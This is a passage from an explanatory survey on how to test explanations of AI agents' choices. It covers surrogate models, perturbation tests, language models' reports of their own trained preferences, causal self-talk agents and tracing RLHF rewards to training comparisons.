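Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, instead trained surrogates on every state that the agent visited in 1,000 episodes. The results for a DQN agent in Lunar Lander still show a conflict:

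| Surrogate | Agreement with the agent | Share of the agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

This happens partly because errors build up. If the tree differed from the agent in 22% of steps, it would take a different action about 44 times in 200 steps, and each could lead to states the agent never visited. The tester measures agreement only on states the agent visited, so the result may not apply to the new ones. Agreement also gives every state the same weight, even though a different choice matters little in a near-tie and can cause a crash just before touchdown. An engineer with access to the agent's scores could measure how much lower the agent scores the tree's choice than its own.

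Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement with the agent as secondary. This suits someone who wants to replace the agent with a simpler policy, but not someone who wants to explain the agent. A surrogate that earns almost twice the agent's return must choose different actions in states that affect the return. Their study of 50 people has a similar limit, because it counted an answer as correct if it matched the decision tree, regardless of what the agent would have done.

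High agreement can also be trivial. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with no branches agrees with it perfectly but explains nothing. Less extreme cases are easy to miss. If a lander fires its main engine in 70% of states, a surrogate that always fires it has 70% agreement. A tester should report the agreement achieved by always choosing the most common action next to the surrogate's.

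A surrogate can agree perfectly with the agent and still be a poor explanation of its preferences, because agreement measures only whether the top actions match. Suppose a robot vacuum scores docking at 3.6, cleaning at 2.2 and waiting at 1. A surrogate that scores docking at 3.6, cleaning at 1 and waiting at 2.2 also docks, but it wrongly ranks waiting above cleaning, and its gap between docking and cleaning is 2.6 instead of 1.4. With nine actions, a surrogate could rank the eight that the agent rejects in any of 40,320 orders and still agree perfectly.

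Training does little to prevent this, because these surrogates learn only from the actions the agent chose. A decision tree trained this way has no scores for the rejected actions. To explain preferences, a surrogate would have to learn the agent's scores, and the tester would have to compare the gaps between scores.

A surrogate can also make the same choices as the agent for different reasons. The car that uses only the direction on each road sign and the car that uses only the distance are perfect surrogates for each other on the signs they encounter.

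### Inputs the agent never meets

Many of these tests share the marginal method's weakness of using inputs that the agent never encountered in training. For example, replacing only plan a's thoroughness creates a thorough clean of four rooms, a combination that appears in neither plan.

Removing a feature by setting it to 0 is also a problem because 0 often has a meaning. Suppose a robot's battery is half full and its gap in favour of docking is 0.5. Setting the battery reading to 0 gives the network the input for an empty battery rather than hiding the battery level, and the gap might rise to 2.5. The comprehensiveness of the battery reading would then be −2. Games have the same problem. Huber and colleagues chose black patches partly because black resembles the background in most Atari games, so a patch removes the object it covers. But in Breakout, a black patch on the wall of bricks looks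 like a tunnel.

Changing the game instead of the pixels ensures that the game could draw the resulting image, but the image may still be unfamiliar to the agent. An agent that always digs its tunnel on one side may never have seen one on the other. In that case, Atrey and colleagues' experiment can show that the agent's behaviour does not generalise, but not how the agent used the tunnels it knew.

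Another solution is to remove a feature and retrain the model without it. Shanklin and colleagues exclude this test from their framework because it changes the model. It is also a poor test of an existing agent's preferences. If an engineer removed the direction and retrained the car that had read only that feature, the car would learn to use the distance and make the same turns. The direction would look unimportant, although the original car used nothing else.

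Testing only on states the agent visits avoids unfamiliar inputs. But like the conditional method, it cannot show which of two matching features the agent uses. An engineer who tests on altered inputs instead can at least check whether several different replacements give similar results.

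## Tests against known preferences and by changing the agent

Testers who change an agent's input don't know the right explanation in advance. Experimenters can know it if they choose the agent's preferences and train the agent to have them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Self-Interpretability* and tested the models' explanations of their own choices.

### Random weights for 100 characters

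Plunkett and colleagues made up 100 characters who each make one kind of choice. For example, Macbeth chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. They rescaled the attributes to a common range, multiplied each by its weight, and added the results for each option. The character chose the option with the higher total.

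They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each character. The examples never included the weights. After training, they gave the models 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using. An explanation should match these *learned weights*, because they describe what the model does even where training did not fully succeed.

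The researchers asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute, ten times per character, and averaged the answers. They asked in separate conversations from the choices, so a model could not work out its weights by looking back at what it had chosen. The table shows how strongly each set of weights correlated with the learned weights, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

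| Weights compared with the learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers planted | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports by the original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after more training on examples of correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports are an important control. A model might guess that Macbeth likes high ceilings because most people do, but the original models' low correlations show that such guesses would not have worked with random weights.

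For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The extra training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is good evidence that the training generalises. However, common sense could have helped with the new characters, since a model may base both its choices and its reports on what most people like.

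This training treated the planted weights, not the learned ones, as the correct reports. A model that recalled the planted weights perfectly would reach a correlation of 0.84 or 0.87 with the learned weights, so correlations of about 0.75 do not show whether reports follow the learned weights where the two differ. Those cases matter most to an engineer because training did not produce the intended preference in them.

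### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation of 0.54 means that the learned weights account for about 29% of the variation in the reported weights, so many individual reports must be quite inaccurate. With a correlation of 0.74, the learned weights account for about 55%.

Even if the reported weights correlated perfectly with the learned ones, they could still be unsound explanations of the model's choices. Suppose a model's learned weights for three attributes are 30, 10 and −20, and it reports 60, 40 and 10. Each report is 30 too high, so the correlation is exactly 1. Now suppose option A differs from option B by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5 on these attributes. The learned weights give 6 − 1 − 10 = −5, so the model chooses B. The reported weights give 12 − 4 + 5 = 13, which would favour A.

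Doubling every weight would also leave the correlation at 1, but it would double every contribution. To test for soundness, an engineer would need to multiply the reported weights by the attribute differences and compare the sum with the model's actual preference gap. For a language model that answers "A" or "B", a natural measure of this gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The reported weights are on a scale from −100 to 100, so the engineer would first have to estimate one conversion factor from some of the choices, and could then measure the residual on the rest. Plunkett and colleagues standardised the weights before comparing them, which removes the scale information this test needs.

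### Accurate choices with inaccurate reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family, whose internal workings they could examine. Plunkett worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. Models of all five sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the planted weights and the weights they used. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the planted weights. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reported weights ended up negatively correlated with the weights they used, and Atkinson and colleagues could not explain why.

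Reports also improved much later than choices. In an early saved copy of a tuned 32-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.82 for choices but only 0.25 for reports. In a later copy, it was 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for reports, though the model had received no training in reporting between the two copies. An engineer who checked only the choices would have missed how much more accurate the reports had become.

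The researchers suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in a layer early enough for its existing language abilities to use. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports were markedly more accurate than when they trained all 40.

A report can be accurate without coming from the process that makes the choice. To look for a shared cause of choices and reports, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, with both models in a pair trained on the same new character. One started from the early copy and reported inaccurately, while the other started from the later copy and reported accurately. Using a version of integrated gradients, they measured how much each newly trained part mattered for choosing and for reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate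 reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical.

They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the training's effect. This test gives stronger evidence than the similarity scores because it changes the model directly. But every accurate reporter in these pairs was built on the copy with more training, so some of the difference could come from the extra training. Comparing characters within a single model, as Atkinson and colleagues also did, avoids this problem. The similarity scores of the two groups also overlap, so a low score is weak evidence of whether a particular model's reports are accurate.

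Researchers disagree about what the original result means. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call it the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but point out that training on choices may also have stored a fact about the preference that the model later recalls without examining how it decides. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the evidence more favourably, citing an experiment in which a model learned to take risks only through a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to its internal activity, and could still describe this tendency.

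The practical danger of explaining preferences from a stored fact is that the fact can go out of date. If more training changed how a model chooses between condos but not its stored description of how it chooses, its reports would describe its old preferences. An experimenter could test for this by planting one set of preference weights, replacing it with another, and checking whether the reports change to match.

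Models do less well when they have to name what mattered in a particular decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the attribute a model named matched the main driver inferred from its choices about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four attributes. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B several documents for each of 200 questions and asked which one would change its decision most if removed. Removing the documents one at a time showed that the model had named the right one for only 26% of the questions.

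Such figures do not show what kind of mistake a model makes. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes an *omission*, when the model does not name information that influenced its answer, from a *false attribution*, when it names information that had no influence. If the robot vacuum that docks because of a night-time penalty gave its low battery as the reason, it would make both mistakes.

### Altering an agent's messages to itself

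An experimenter can also change the factor an explanation names and see whether the agent's preference changes as the explanation implies. This works by design in an ESP agent because its scores depend only on its predictions. If an engineer lowers the original vacuum cleaner's stranding prediction from 0.18 to 0, its score for cleaning rises from 2.2 to 4. That is higher than the 3.6 for docking, so the robot now cleans.

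*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022) trains an agent to depend on its own explanations. The paper sets out five criteria for a good explanation system, which should produce outputs people understand, express different kinds of content, work at scale, interfere little with the agent, and be faithful. A common approach is to use a *decoder*, a network trained to read information out of the agent's memory. Decoders do well on the first four criteria but not on faithfulness, because they show what information is in the memory but not whether the agent uses it.

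The paper distinguishes *correlational faithfulness*, where the agent's behaviour usually matches the explanation, from *causal faithfulness*, where altering the explanation changes the behaviour to match. An ordinary decoder can have only the correlational kind, because the agent never receives its output. Feeding the output back to the agent as a message barely helped, because the agent's memory already contained everything in the message, so the agent did not need to learn to use it.

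*Causal Self-Talk* solves this by sometimes replacing the agent's memory with an earlier one during training while keeping the current message. The message then contains information that the memory lacks. The researchers tried three training goals for the agent after the swap:

- earn as much reward as possible
- reconstruct the memory it would otherwise have had
- act as it would have acted with that memory

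The researchers tested the method in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with a made-up tag such as "dax" or "gavagai", and the agent has to collect the duck with a given tag. The tags usually stay in the same rooms between trials but have a 10% chance of being shuffled, so the agent has to remember where they are. The researchers trained the agent's messages to state which room each tag is in.

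To measure causal faithfulness, the researchers gave the agent a message naming a random room as the right duck's location, then recorded how often it went there next. With either kind of decoder, the agent went there at or barely above the chance rate. With all three versions of Causal Self-Talk, it went there much more often, and correlational faithfulness stayed about the same as with the decoders. The researchers also tried messages that were sentences about a single tag. With these, training for reward still worked best, copying the usual behaviour worked moderately well, and reconstructing the memory either disrupted learning or had no effect.

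Agents could also use true messages about freshly shuffled tags to earn reward, which shows that they understood the content. But training for reward may not succeed on other tasks. In this task, an accurate message about the ducks is also the most useful one, but the paper acknowledges that accuracy and reward may not always go together.

Another limitation of the test is that an altered message worked only when the researchers reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode. In normal operation, the agent has both the memory and the message, and it might rely on the memory alone. This resembles the robot with two battery sensors, where either reading is enough to make it dock. The experiment shows that the agent will act on the message once its memory is reset, but not that the message caused its original choice.

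The messages also contain beliefs but not how much each belief contributes to a preference. "The dax is in the red room" may be the reason the agent goes there, but the message does not give how much of the preference gap between going to the red room and going to the blue one is due to that belief.

### Tracing a reward to training comparisons

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to score the preferred responses higher, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain a bad response by finding the comparisons that might have led the reward model to score it highly.

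In one example, a user asks what to wear to an interview at a coffee shop, and the model suggests leggings and a loose-fitting tee. One of the comparisons the method found is about comfortable, casual trousers. The person who made it preferred a response recommending leggings, which was reasonable for that question but misleading for an interview.

The method represents each response by a list of numbers φ from the reward model's last hidden layer, so the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. It represents each training comparison by the difference between the φ of the preferred response and the φ of the rejected one. It then adds comparisons to the explanation, nearest first, until some weighted average of their differences equals the φ of the bad response. The same average then applies to the rewards:

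r(x,y) = ω₁Δ₁ + ω₂Δ₂ + … + ωₙΔₙ

Here r(x,y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, Δᵢ is the preferred response's lead in comparison i, and the weights ω are nonnegative and add up to 1. If no weighted average of the training comparisons matches the response exactly, the method explains the closest point that a weighted average can match. The sum then equals that point's reward, which may differ from the response's reward.

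This sum is exact, but it explains the reward of one response, not its lead over another. The training comparisons are already differences, so an engineer could in principle look for an average of them that matches φ(y₁) − φ(y₂). The contributions would then add up to the reward model's preference for y₁ over y₂. But an exact sum would not show that these comparisons caused the preference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that several sets can satisfy the equation, and the reward model learned its scores from all the comparisons together.

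### Whether unlearning the comparisons changed the preference

Liu and colleagues used the comparisons they found to repair the model. In one of their four set-ups, 147 of the responses to 500 prompts (29.4%) were unsatisfactory, and they traced these to 1,073 comparisons, 2.4% of the reward model's training data. They adjusted the reward model to make it less likely to agree with those comparisons. They then used the adjusted reward model to train the language model on the prompts with unsatisfactory responses, while keeping its behaviour on the other prompts close to what it was before.

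On the prompts with bad responses, a separate reward model or GPT-4 preferred the repaired models' responses to the old ones 69% to 81% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that the explanations were accurate, but the improvement could have other causes. For example, they had selected the old responses for their low scores, so new ones would often do better by chance.

The repaired models also improved on prompts whose old responses were satisfactory. In the set-up with 147 bad responses, one repaired model won 76.5% of the time on the prompts that had produced them and 73.4% on all 500, which implies about 72% on the rest. The repair therefore seems to have made the model better in general, so its success on the bad responses is weak evidence about what caused them. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen comparisons would be a natural control, but Liu and colleagues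 do not report one.

Liu and colleagues also do not report whether the original bad responses lost their high learned rewards. Even a drop in those rewards would be weak evidence for the explanation, because the equation nearly guarantees it. If the φ values stay fixed and unlearning lowers the lead in every comparison on the list, it must also lower the weighted average of those leads, which is the response's reward. The reward would fall even if other comparisons had taught the reward model to score the response highly. A better test would be to train a new reward model without the listed comparisons and see whether it still ranks the bad response above a good one. They rejected retraining as a way to repair the model because it is expensive and could harm other responses, but neither objection makes it a worse test of the explanation.

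Their argument also assumes that a response must have a high learned reward because the language model wrote it. RLHF normally includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the model's behaviour before this training. If the training finds the best possible policy π for this objective, then

log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

where π₀ is the earlier model and all the terms are for the same prompt. Suppose the earlier model was 20 times as likely to write y₂ as y₁, the reward model scores y₁ higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The reward multiplies the odds in favour of y₁ by about 7.4, so the trained model is still 2.7 times as likely to write y₂. No explanation of the rewards alone could account for this preference, because the rewards favour the other response.

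### Rewards built from named attributes

Some reward models are easier to explain because they first score a response on named attributes and then combine the scores. Suppose such a model gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, clarity 0.3 and brevity 0.2, and compares two responses to the same prompt:

| Attribute | Response A | Response B | Contribution to B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 6 | −1.0 |
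| Clarity | 6 | 7 | +0.3 |
| Brevity | 3 | 8 | +1.0 |
| Reward | 6.4 | 6.7 | +0.3 |

The contributions soundly explain why the reward model ranks B first, because the model uses exactly this sum. They remain sound if the weights change from prompt to prompt, since both responses answer the same prompt. Any other term in the reward, such as a penalty for repetition, needs its own row.

The explanation can mislead if the weights also depend on the response. Suppose both responses score 8 for accuracy, but the model gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 for B and 0.4 for A. Accuracy then adds 0.8 to B's lead. The sum is still exact, but a reader would wrongly assume that B was more accurate. A non-linear combination needs a method such as integrated gradients, as in an ESP agent.

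The sum cannot show whether the "clarity" score measures clarity. If the reward model learned only from people's overall preferences, nothing in its training tied the name "clarity" to that score. Training each score on ratings of its own attribute helps, but the experiments on concept bottleneck models showed that a number trained this way can still carry other information. The human judgements may also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues give an example from a widely used dataset in which the rejected response was more specific and useful than the preferred one.

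People may also mean something different by an attribute's name than the designer does. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people say they value in AI responses and what they reward, represents each attribute in three ways: as a single feature designed to approximate it, as a combination of twelve features fitted to people's ratings of it, and as an aggregate of the ratings themselves. The researchers fitted the combinations on half of the participants and applied them to the other half. An engineer could likewise check a reward model's scores against ratings from new people.

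A more direct check is to change one attribute of a response. If an engineer replaces a correct date with a wrong one of the same length, the accuracy score should fall, while the clarity and brevity scores should stay almost the same. If the clarity score also falls, some of what the chart shows as clarity is accuracy.
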